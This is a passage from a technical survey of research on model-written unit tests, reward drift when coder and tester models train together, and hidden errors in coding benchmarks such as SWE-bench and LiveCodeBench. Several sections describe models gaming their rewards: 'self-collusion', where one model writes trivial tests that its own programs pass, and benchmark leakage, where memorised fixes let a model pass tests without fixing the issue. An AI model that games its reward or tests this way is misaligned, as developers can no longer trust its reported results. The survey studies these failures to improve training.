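*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied the tests that models write. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten programs for every problem in three benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers kept the wrong program that failed the fewest benchmark tests, excluding any that failed more than half. They then had the model write tests under several conditions. In one, it started a fresh session and saw only the task description. In another, it wrote the tests in the same conversation as the wrong program, as it might for a developer using a coding assistant. A test counted as catching the error if the wrong program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

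Tests written from the task alone caught about 25 percent of the wrong programs, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the code, and the rate fell for all five models. When the researchers showed the model the program in a fresh session, leaving out the task description made a difference of only 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code to decide what the right answer was. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't bring the rate back up.

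Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the gap. The tests ran 95 to 99 percent of the lines on average, whether the model wrote them from the task alone or after writing the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and was told to verify its work, compared with 4,374 from the task alone, but the larger set caught fewer errors.

Tests written from the task alone often included fewer inputs that made the wrong program misbehave, yet they caught more errors, most likely because their expected outputs were more often correct. In the running example, a model that has just written the strict comparison might well test [1,2] and [2,3], then expect two separate intervals because that is what its code returns. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure the correctness of the expected outputs directly, so this explanation is an inference.

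Even in the better condition, the tests missed three quarters of the wrong programs, partly because the researchers picked errors that were hard to find. Each model tested only its own programs, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would have caught more errors.

A more serious limit for the question of benchmark gains is that every wrong program in the experiment had failed at least one benchmark test, so none of these errors could be a blind spot shared with that benchmark. If a coder learned to make them more often, its benchmark score would fall. The experiment therefore supports the premise that a model's tests accept its errors, but it cannot show whether the benchmark also accepts some of the model's errors.

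An error can mislead a model that didn't write it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used bugs from open-source Java projects, for which both the buggy and the repaired code exist. They had eleven models write tests for 318 methods, working from one version or the other, and ran every test on both versions.

| Average share of all tests | Model saw the buggy code | Model saw the repaired code |
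|---|---|---|
| Tests that required the buggy behaviour | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Tests that caught the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |

With the buggy code, the models thus wrote eight times as many tests that would fail on the repaired code, and about a third as many that would find the bug. In another condition, the models got only the method's signature and the surrounding class, without the method's code or a description of it. Their tests then caught the bug in about 55 of the 318 methods on average, compared with 45 when the models had the buggy code.

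Human developers had written the bugs, so the models must have picked up the errors by reading the code. A second model that reads the coder's program before writing tests can pick up errors in the same way. Greater ability may not prevent this. The models that caught the most bugs when they saw repaired code also wrote the most tests requiring the buggy behaviour when they saw buggy code.

Hiding the program from the tester removes this influence, but not a misunderstanding of the task that the coder and tester share. A model that interprets the task as keeping touching intervals separate will write the wrong expected output even without access to the strict program.

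### Untried inputs and wrong expected outputs

Most of the tests that missed the Java bugs were valid, rather than tests with wrong expected outputs. Of the tests that passed on the buggy code, about 94 percent also passed on the repaired code. Only about 6 percent required the wrong behaviour.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately whether tests trigger errors in model-written programs and whether they detect them. An error is *triggered* if some test input makes the wrong program and the reference solution return different outputs, and *detected* only if the test also fails. They collected 6,066 wrong programs whose errors were hard to expose, had models write tests for them, and selected suites that ran as many lines or branches as the full collection of tests. They also selected suites by mutation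 testing, which inserts small artificial errors into a program and checks whether the tests then fail.

The suites triggered 32 to 39 percent of the errors, depending on the selection method, but detected only 1 to 2 percent. So of 100 wrong programs, more than 60 never received an input that triggered the error. Another 30 to 38 did receive one, but passed the test despite their wrong answer. Even when the researchers ran all the tests instead of a selection, they detected only about 3 to 8 percent of the errors, depending on the benchmark.

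Hamidi and colleagues looked for these errors by adding model-written inputs to the benchmarks' own tests and comparing each program's outputs with the reference solution's. Their collection can therefore include errors that the original benchmark tests miss. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues excluded such errors by design. But the collection is still limited to errors that showed up on an input that came from a benchmark writer or a model.

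They then took the inputs that had exposed an error and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the program. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1 to 28.6 percent. The improvement appeared only in the suites selected by mutation testing. Seeing the wrong code is therefore part of the problem, but many tests still missed the error when the code was hidden. The models may have misunderstood those tasks or been unable to work out the right answer.

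A wrong expected output does more harm in training than an input that the tests never try, as the earlier group of eight programs showed. A developer who has a correct reference solution can replace the wrong output. *Label-free training* has no trusted tests or reference solutions, so nobody can make that correction.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest how much the correction helps. They used problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, with 50 tests for each. A suite succeeded only if it rejected every wrong human submission they had collected for that problem. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, 11.3 percent of the suites succeeded. When the inputs were random and the outputs came from a reference solution, 23.4 percent did. The standard is strict, since their full dataset has about 37 wrong submissions per problem. Still, about three quarters of the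 suites failed even though all their expected outputs were correct, so the fault must have been in the inputs.

### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

Adding random inputs brought little improvement. On a newer set of 270 contest problems, Ma and colleagues found that 20 tests per problem rejected 77.8 percent of the wrong submissions and 50 tests rejected 81.1 percent. They attribute this to correlation between the tests. If one random list of intervals fails to expose an error, the next probably will too, because both are the same kind of list.

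Their formula starts with *p*, the average probability that a single test detects an error, and ρ, the average correlation between the results of two tests. A suite of *n* correlated tests is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The probability of detecting an error is then about 1 − (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*<sub>eff</sub>. As *n* grows, *n*<sub>eff</sub> approaches 1/ρ, so detection levels off near

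$$1 - (1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests is worth only ten independent ones.

| Number of tests | Detection if the tests are independent | Detection if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 65% |

The formula describes the flattening well, but it is an approximation, and the limit it predicts is unreliable. Suppose each test has a 19 percent chance of detecting any given error among 53 percent of a coder's errors, and no chance of detecting the rest. The average *p* and ρ are then both about 0.1, but detection can never exceed 53 percent. If instead every error had some chance of detection, enough tests would eventually find them all, whatever the values of *p* and ρ. The true ceiling is the share of errors that the method of writing tests can detect, and the remaining errors are the method's blind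 spots.

Using human solutions to choose the inputs can raise that ceiling. In the same study, Ma and colleagues gave a model correct and incorrect human solutions to each problem and had it work out which inputs would distinguish them. Fifty tests made this way rejected 90.6 percent of the wrong submissions, 9.5 percentage points more than fifty random inputs did. But the method only works for problems that many people have already tried to solve, and it might still miss errors that no human made.

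### Tests that suit the coder's own errors

The evidence on whether a model's tests miss its own errors is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that models easily passed their own tests but did much worse on AtCoder's official tests, which suggests that the models' tests leave out what the models find hard. But they also found that test suites built mainly from model-generated data caught errors in model-written programs more often than errors in human-written ones. They consider this a weakness, because such suites overstate the quality of programs that contain the kinds of errors humans make.

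Tests tuned to the errors that models make might be an advantage in training, where the coder is a model. Missing mistakes that only people make would do no harm. But human and model errors overlap. Ma and colleagues list integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage, among the human errors that model-written tests neglect, and Nogueira and colleagues found the same error in programs written by models.

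The two findings are also compatible because most model errors are easy to find. Hamidi and colleagues started with 73,785 wrong programs and excluded 43,272 of them, or 59 percent, because ordinary tests caught them easily. A test suite could catch all of those and look well suited to the coder while missing nearly all the rest.

Ma and colleagues also found that model errors are more alike than human errors. This makes the choice of tests matter more, because one well-chosen input can expose a whole group of similar mistakes, and they all pass if the tester overlooks it. For example, a single obtuse triangle with the right expected output would have caught the circle mistake in all three programming languages.

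Training then changes which errors are left. Suppose 40 of a coder's 100 programs are wrong, and the training tests reject 36 of those and accept 4. The tests catch 90 percent of the errors. Training teaches the coder to avoid 30 of the 36 errors that earned no reward, but has no effect on the 4 that the tests accepted. Ten programs are still wrong, and the same tests catch only 60 percent of them.

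The coder in this example has improved, and its hidden errors are no more common than before. But 4 of the 94 programs that pass now contain them, and removing them earns no reward from the tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a similar trade-off for N-version programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse. If two coders learn from the same tests, both lose the errors that those tests catch, and the errors they still share are more likely to be ones that the tests miss. The errors in solutions that passed LiveCodeBench and then failed on LeetCode were of this kind, since one set of tests had already missed them.

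## How the reward moves away from correctness when coder and tester train together

Reinforcement learning changes the coder with every update, and some systems train the tester at the same time. The reward can move away from correctness in two ways. The verifier may change, because training alters the tester or because the rule for interpreting its tests stops working well. Or the verifier may stay the same while the coder's remaining errors become ones that it accepts. Freezing the tester keeps it from getting worse, but the coder can still move towards its blind spots.

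### A fixed verifier and a changing coder

Training removes the errors that the tests catch, so the tests' detection rate fell from 90 to 60 percent in the earlier example. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of a similar effect in a language model that judged answers without a reference answer. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the judge's *true negative rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so α, the fraction of wrong outputs that pass, rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

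The measurement did not come from reinforcement learning, and the verifier was not a test suite. Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that have tests or reference answers.

A lower true negative rate also doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, because a stronger model may make fewer errors. If a weak model gets 40 of 100 answers right and a stronger one gets 80 right, the verifier accepts about 19 of the weak model's 60 wrong answers and about 17 of the stronger model's 20. If the stronger model had got only 60 right, the verifier would have accepted about 33 of its 40 wrong answers, which is more than it accepted from the weak model.

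In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) used a system called UTRL to train a tester to expose errors in a coder's programs. They then held the tester fixed and trained the coder to pass its tests. The tests caught 63 percent of the coder's programs before this training and 37 percent after it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new programs were harder to distinguish from correct ones.

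Many of those programs were still wrong. The coder trained with UTRL solved 14.1 percent of the problems in the evaluation set of TACO, a collection of programming-contest tasks, according to the dataset's own tests. The generated tests caught only 37 percent of programs after the coder's training. If both figures describe the same coder, about 86 percent of its programs were wrong, and about 49 percent were wrong but accepted. Before training, the tests caught 63 percent, so at most 37 percent could have been wrong but accepted, and that share grew by at least 12 points.

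This is verifier drift but not a shared blind spot, because TACO's tests rejected the programs that the generated tests accepted. The coder still learned, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a coder trained on the ground-truth tests supplied with TACO.

### What ties the reward to correct answers

How far a reward can drift depends on what ties it to correct behaviour. Liang and colleagues recommend describing separately what information a test generator has during training, generation and evaluation. For example, a generator may be given only the task description when it writes tests, but have been trained with rewards that depended on a reference solution.

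*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, in which a single model learns both the coder and tester roles. Code-A1, introduced earlier, and UTRL train a separate model for each role. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single model, but its basic version has no trusted tests or solutions.

| System | Anchor during training | Source of the coder's reward |
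|---|---|---|
| CURE | Ground-truth tests | The ground-truth tests |
| Code-A1 | Reference solution | Generated tests, with wrong expected outputs replaced |
| UTRL | Reference solution | Generated tests, without those that the reference solution fails |
| ZeroCoder, basic version | None | Agreement between generated programs and generated tests |

CURE trains without ground-truth code, but it still needs labels in the form of ground-truth tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and a sandbox runs every program on both the generated and the ground-truth tests. The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes. The generated tests don't affect this reward, so a tester that gets worse can't corrupt it.

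The ground-truth tests also supply labels for training the tester. A program counts as correct if it passes every ground-truth test. If every correct program passes a generated test, that test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the generated test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

This rule favours tests that are valid and demanding, but it also passes the blind spots of the ground-truth tests on to the tester. In the earlier group of eight interval programs, three are correct, two use the strict comparison and three crash. The table shows the reward that three generated tests would earn on this group.

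| Generated test | Reward if the ground-truth tests isolate a touching pair | Reward if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list, right expected output | +3 | +3 |
| Touching pair, right expected output | +5 | 0 |
| Touching pair, wrong expected output | −2 | 0 |

In the last column, the strict programs count as correct because they pass all the ground-truth tests. The valid test for the touching pair therefore looks faulty, since two "correct" programs fail it. It gets the same reward as the test with the wrong answer, and less than the test that can't detect the error. Training would teach the tester to avoid the one input that exposes the strict programs.

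CURE raised the one-shot coding accuracy of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by an average of 5.3 points across LiveBench, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model's accuracy rose from 33.5 to 40.5 percent. The share of generated tests with correct expected outputs rose by an average of 37.8 points. That makes the tests more trustworthy, but a correct test can still be too easy to catch an error.

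### When more tests make selection worse

Developers also use generated tests to choose among programs. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes several programs and the developer keeps the one that passes the most generated tests. Wang and colleagues derived CURE's tester reward from a condition under which this method selects a correct program over a wrong one.

Let *p<sub>u</sub>* be the probability that a generated test is correct. Let *p*<sub>01</sub> be the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test, and *p*<sub>00</sub> the probability that it passes an incorrect one. The model assumes that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect test. Its expected lead per test is then

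$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is the chance that the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which puts the correct program one point ahead. The second is the chance that the test has a wrong expected output and the wrong program matches it, which puts the correct program one point behind. If μ is positive, the probability that the correct program wins approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. With *m* tests, it is at least about

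$$1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

If μ is negative, the same probability approaches 0.

In the table, the ordinary problem uses the values of *p*<sub>01</sub> and *p*<sub>00</sub> measured after training with CURE's reward. The other numbers are illustrative and describe a problem on which the tester often makes the same mistake as the wrong program.

| | Ordinary problem | Problem with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
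| Test is correct, *p<sub>u</sub>* | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong program passes a correct test, *p*<sub>01</sub> | 0.365 | 0.5 |
| Wrong program passes an incorrect test, *p*<sub>00</sub> | 0.091 | 0.6 |
| Expected lead per test, μ | 0.42 | −0.27 |
| Correct program wins with 1 test | 44% | 15% |
| Correct program wins with 16 tests | more than 99% | about 5% |

On the ordinary problem, extra tests average out the occasional bad one. On the other problem, they make the wrong choice almost certain.

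The proof treats the tests as independent draws with the same probabilities, because the model generates them separately. This is reasonable for one problem and one pair of programs, but the result then depends on μ for that problem, and μ can be positive on average without being positive on every problem. If 80 percent of problems resemble the middle column and 20 percent the right-hand one, the average μ is 0.28. Even unlimited tests would then pick the correct program on only 80 percent of the problems, whereas applying the theorem to the average would suggest that enough tests always pick it. Sampling tests separately doesn't make their errors independent across problems, because every test for a given problem comes from the same understanding of the task.

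The shared-mistake case requires a high *p*<sub>00</sub>, which is unusual when wrong answers vary a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment that rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer. At the start of training, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so correctly earned no reward. Wrong answers are more likely to match when a task has only two possible outputs or an ambiguous description, two cases that the CURE paper mentions. They also match exactly when the coder and the tester misread the task in the same way, for example if both keep touching intervals separate.

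If the training reward is the share of generated tests that a program passes, μ is the correct program's average reward minus the wrong program's. When μ is negative, GRPO tends to reinforce the wrong program.

CURE's reward design improves the probabilities. With a simpler rule that rewarded any test passed by all the correct programs, *p*<sub>01</sub> was 42.2 percent and *p*<sub>00</sub> was 14.7 percent, compared with 36.5 and 9.1 percent under CURE. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many problems have a negative μ.

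### A frozen tester as the only reward

In CURE's main experiments, a negative μ could not affect the coder's reward, which came from ground-truth tests. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues froze a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with CURE and used its tests, instead of ground-truth tests, as the only source of reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the gains in coding, test writing and best-of-16 selection were comparable to those from training on ground-truth tests.

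The trial is good evidence that a trained tester can replace ground-truth tests in training a new coder. It doesn't show that training works without labels, since the tester had learned from ground-truth tests. The tester was also frozen, so it couldn't drift. The coder could still have moved towards errors that the tester accepts, but it had only 150 steps to do so.

Similar scores also can't show that the two rewards were equally close to correctness. If the ground-truth tests never isolate a touching pair, the frozen tester has learned not to test for one either. Both runs could then reinforce strict comparisons, and a benchmark with the same gap would score them equally.

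Fan and colleagues found that fixed tests from an untrained tester were much less useful. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write one set of tests before training, then trained it as a coder on those tests alone. Its average coding score fell from 34.7 to 31.1. They suggest fixed tests become too weak as the coder improves. But CURE's tester was also fixed and worked well, so the quality of the tests at the start probably matters more. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and training data.

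### Opposing rewards and separate models

When one model writes both programs and tests, it might learn to make its own work easier, which the Code-A1 paper calls *self-collusion*. If the model can see its program, it can write trivial tests that the program passes, and the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. Developers can avoid this by hiding the program from the tester, but then the tests can't target that program's mistakes.

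Whether self-collusion increases reward depends on how the system combines the coder's and tester's rewards. If GRPO compares each test suite only with other suites for the same problem, a trivial suite still scores below a demanding one, whatever reward the coder gets. A combined reward for a program and its tests would create a stronger incentive to collude. Trivial tests can also appear without collusion if the reward depends only on whether tests are valid. The self-play baseline in the Code-A1 experiments never let the tester see the program, so they didn't test whether self-collusion occurs.

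Code-A1 addresses this by giving the coder and the tester, two separate models, opposing rewards. The coder writes eight programs for each problem. For each program, the tester reads the task and the code and writes eight suites of five tests. A reference solution then corrects any wrong expected outputs.

The system also stores tests that programs failed in earlier steps, in what Wang and colleagues call a Mistake Book. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored and the new tests. Let *V* be the share of new tests that were valid as the tester wrote them, and let *P*<sub>old</sub> and *P*<sub>new</sub> be the coder's two pass rates. The tester's reward is

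$$R_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

Suppose a program passes 80 percent of the stored tests and 40 percent of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The coder earns 0.6 and the tester earns 0.75. If the program passed all the new tests instead, the coder would earn 0.9 and the tester 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program returned the same set more than once if the list had many repeated numbers. It passed both the dataset's tests and the untrained tester's, so the two shared a blind spot. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the error. CURE's labelling rule would have counted the faulty program as correct because it passed the dataset's tests. A reference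 solution can supply the right answer for any input, including inputs missing from the dataset.

Code-A1's gains over training on the dataset's tests were small. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct's average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench from 51.21 to 56.95 percent, compared with 56.23 for the dataset's tests and 55.88 for self-play. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods scored within 0.35 points of one another.

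Code-A1's advantage over the single-model baseline seems to have come from letting the tester read the code, and may not have come from separating the models. When Wang and colleagues hid the program from the tester, the smallest model's average fell to 55.00, below that baseline. In the previous section's experiments, by contrast, reading wrong code made testers miss more errors, probably in part because they copied its behaviour into their expected outputs. Code-A1 avoids that problem by using the reference solution to correct those outputs.

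A tester rewarded for making programs fail can make any program fail by asserting a wrong answer. UTRL therefore discards tests that the reference solution fails. It then rewards the tester for the share of eight sampled programs that fail at least one remaining test, and for the number of valid tests, up to a limit. When Lee and colleagues removed the reward for validity, more than half of the tests were invalid, compared with less than 35 percent in the full system. When they rewarded only the proportion of valid tests, without requiring a minimum number, the tester ended up writing a few trivial ones.

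The share of programs the tester caught fell from 63 percent to about 37 percent after the coder improved. Training the tester further with the opposing reward raised that share to about 45 percent. It was still well below 63 percent, partly because some programs had become correct.

Using UTRL's tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on TACO from about 8 to 14.9 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for tests from GPT-4.1. TACO's ground-truth tests raised it to 21.0 percent, so UTRL's tests achieved only about half the improvement that ground-truth tests did.

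Some shared mistakes survive this kind of training. In both systems, the coder and the tester start from the same base model, so they may overlook the same inputs. An opposing reward makes a test with an isolated touching pair valuable, but GRPO can reinforce that test only if the tester generates it at least once. That may never happen if the tester's interpretation of the task doesn't lead to such a test.

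A shared misreading of the task has different effects in the two systems. Suppose the tester writes a test with the touching pair but gives two separate intervals as the expected output. Code-A1 corrects the expected output, and the strict program fails. UTRL discards the test, so the pair goes untested and the strict program passes. Even in Code-A1, the tester loses part of its validity reward for the wrong answer, which somewhat discourages it from testing inputs that it gets wrong.

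Neither system protects against an error in the reference solution. If the reference solution uses the strict comparison, Code-A1 replaces the correct expected output with a wrong one, and UTRL discards the valid test. Using separate models with opposing rewards can't fix this, because both models learn from the same wrong answer.

### Training on agreement alone

ZeroCoder has no reference solution for checking the coder or the tester. The model writes eight programs and eight tests for each problem, and a sandbox runs every program on every test. A fixed rule, called a *selector*, then uses the results to pick a group of programs that are probably correct. The simplest selector, MaxPass, picks the programs that pass the most tests. CodeT groups programs with identical results and favours the group with the strongest agreement. B4 estimates which programs and tests are correct with Bayesian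 methods, using fixed assumptions about how often they go wrong.

A program earns one point if the selector picks it and none otherwise. A test earns a point if a randomly chosen program from the selected group passes it. It earns more for rejecting *mutants*, copies of that program with small artificial changes, and loses a point if it can't run. Without the reward for rejecting mutants, a test that accepts everything would earn as much as a strict one. The weight on this reward rises from 1 to 1.5 during training so that the tester, which is weak at first, learns to write valid tests before strict ones.

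The reward works well if the selected programs are correct, but it can strengthen a mistake that the coder and tester share. Suppose two of eight interval programs are correct, five use the strict comparison and one crashes. Five of the eight tests use ordinary lists, and three wrongly expect touching intervals to stay separate. The strict programs pass all eight tests and the correct ones pass five. MaxPass therefore selects the strict programs, which receive an advantage of +0.77. The correct programs receive −1.29, the same as the program that crashes.

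The tester's reward makes this worse. The tester earns the point for agreement on the three wrong tests because the strict program passes them, but would not earn it for a test with the right answer. Changing `<` to `<=`, a typical mutation, also turns the strict program into the correct one. The wrong tests reject that mutant, so the extra reward meant to make tests more discriminating encourages the tester to write tests that reject the correct program.

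Training on agreement still helped in practice. Fan and colleagues averaged six scores from LiveCodeBench, MBPP, CodeForces and the three difficulty levels of APPS. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one setting of B4 raised the average from 34.7 to 39.8, while MaxPass, CodeT and the other setting of B4 raised it only to between 35.1 and 36.3. The larger gain depended on choosing the right B4 setting, which would have been hard for a developer to do in advance without labels.

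Before training, 84.4 percent of the model's tests for LiveCodeBench problems had the right expected output, judged against a larger model's solution that passed the official tests. With MaxPass and both settings of B4, that share fell to between 68.4 and 75.2 percent, although the tests rejected more mutants. With CodeT, it rose to 91.3 percent. On MBPP, it rose slightly with all four selectors. So the tester can become better at telling programs apart while writing more tests with wrong expected outputs on some kinds of problem.

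### Selector drift and its repair

Fan and colleagues also tested the selectors by sampling 300 training problems and calculating, at several points during training, the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. With the fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call the decline in accuracy *selector drift* and attribute it to the selectors' fixed assumptions, which no longer match the coder and tester as they change. MaxPass, for example, assumes that the tests are reliable enough to separate right programs from wrong ones.

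Their repair, DyB4, adjusts B4 using 10 problems that have reference solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for those problems. The system tries 80 combinations of B4's two main assumptions and keeps the one whose selected programs most often pass the reference tests. This takes about 2 percent of each step's time.

With DyB4, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 42.2, close to the 43.2 it reached with ground-truth solutions and tests for every problem. The 10 labelled problems also supplied ordinary rewards, so Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same problems for a fair comparison. DyB4 beat the best fixed selector on each of the three models, by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

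The size of the benefit is uncertain. The B4 setting that scored 39.8 without labels scored only 37.1 with the 10 labelled problems. Extra correct rewards are unlikely to have caused that drop, so differences of two or three points may be chance. Two of the six averaged scores also come from only 60 problems each. The consistent advantage across three models is better evidence for recalibration than any single gain.

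The official tests define drift, and DyB4 selects its setting using the reference tests. If neither set includes an isolated touching pair, a selector that always picks strict programs appears to have no errors. The repair makes the selector agree more closely with the labelled problems' tests, but those tests may have the same blind spots as the benchmark.

Recalibration also can't add information that the generated programs and tests lack. If the strict programs and the wrong tests agree strongly enough, B4 may select them under all 80 combinations. And 10 problems can represent only a few kinds of error, so a setting that works well on them may still favour the wrong group on a problem with touching intervals.

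ZeroCoder trained for only 150 steps, so longer training might reveal more drift. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer. Within about 260 steps, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Those rewards didn't come from running programs on tests, so the results may not carry over to ZeroCoder. But Fan and colleagues also chose their 10 problems at random, so a longer run would be a useful test of the repair.

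## What benchmark tests let through, and how much they share with training tests

Errors that the training tests miss can raise a benchmark score only if the benchmark tests miss them too. Several groups have estimated what share of the programs that pass a benchmark are wrong, usually by running those programs on stronger tests. Recent estimates vary from about 2 to 40 percent, partly because the groups examined very different programs. There is much less evidence on whether training rewards these same errors.

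### Early corrections to small test suites

The best-known correction is EvalPlus, which *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced in 2023. It adds tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each, to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A language model first writes some inputs for each problem. A program then makes many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues put the resulting drop in pass rates at 15 percent.

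Small changes to a test input are good at exposing some errors, such as mishandling intervals that touch. Changing one number by 1 in the interval list [1,2], [3,5] gives eight new lists, and the intervals touch in two of them, compared with about one in 7,500 random two-interval lists. But small changes also keep the new inputs close to the old ones. On their 270 newer contest problems, Ma and colleagues found that fifty EvalPlus tests rejected 71.1 percent of the wrong submissions, while fifty random tests rejected 81.1 percent.

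In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues used a similar method for CodeContests, the dataset behind DeepMind's contest-programming system AlphaCode. They took 50 problems that a small model appeared to have solved and inspected one passing program for each. With only the tests collected from contest sites, 62 percent of these programs were wrong. They then added slightly altered inputs, kept those on which 30 correct human solutions agreed, and removed problems with too few tests. When they repeated the inspection, 4 percent of the programs, or two in 50, were wrong. Another 42 percent gave the right answers but were too slow for the contest's time limit, a fault that small changes to small inputs are unlikely to expose.

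Both corrections were made when models were much weaker, but stronger models also score lower when a benchmark has more tests. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, this happened to every model, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Wrong and wrongly rejected patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's daily work. A model receives the source code of an open-source Python project and a description of an issue, and must write a *patch*, a set of code changes that resolves the issue. The tests come from the project's developers, who wrote them for their own fix. SWE-bench's builders checked only that this fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

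*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests in two stages. A model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and further tests to reject those that also passed the first-stage tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the leaderboard.

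One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string, but Django's settings can also hold a number. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to a string. A numeric password is an untried input, like the isolated touching pair.

Since the 30 agents attempted 500 tasks each, their average score was 73.6 percent. If every rejected patch was wrong, the hidden-error share *H* was 14.6 points and the corrected average was 59.0 percent. The correction varied between agents. The top agent dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and fell to fifth place, while the second agent dropped from 77.4 to 65.4 percent and moved into first. Their hidden-error shares differed by 4.6 points, more than three times the original gap between their scores. A coder's hidden-error share could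 change by a similar amount during training.

A stronger suite can also reject correct patches. In *SWE-ABS*, the model saw the developers' fix when it wrote the new tests, although a later step loosened tests that demanded details of that fix. The Django issue asked for a refactoring and didn't mention numeric passwords, so someone could defend the 25 patches. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes generated tests that caught a wrong program but also made most correct ones time out, and other tests that used inputs the problem didn't allow. When Zhang audited rewarded programs that stronger tests had rejected, only 47.57 percent were actually wrong. Stronger tests must also miss some errors, so the true share of wrong patches could be above or below 19.78 percent.

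OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, but mainly for other reasons. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. In 59.4 percent of them, engineers found serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct patches. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

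The other reason was leakage. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Leakage can also help a model pass overly strict tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them mentioned an unstated parameter that it had learned from Django's release notes.

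In the identity *M* = *C* + *H* − *N*, *SWE-ABS* estimates *H*, and OpenAI's audit concerns *N*, the correct programs that fail the tests. A model that has memorised the names the tests require can reduce *N* without getting better at fixing issues. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 percent), though earlier models may have solved some of these tasks.

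OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the company had withdrawn its endorsement. Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about the same share of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent solved only 45.89 percent of SWE-Bench Pro.

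### Two checks of LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench takes some of its problems from LeetCode, which judges submissions with its own hidden tests. Researchers can therefore take programs that passed the benchmark and submit them to LeetCode. Ma and colleagues did this and found errors in 20 percent of solutions to medium problems and 40 percent of solutions to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures how precisely models repair faulty programs, reports only 4 rejections among 216 programs (1.85 percent).

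| | Ma and colleagues | *Precise Debugging Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|
| What the models wrote | Whole solutions | Repairs to programs with inserted errors |
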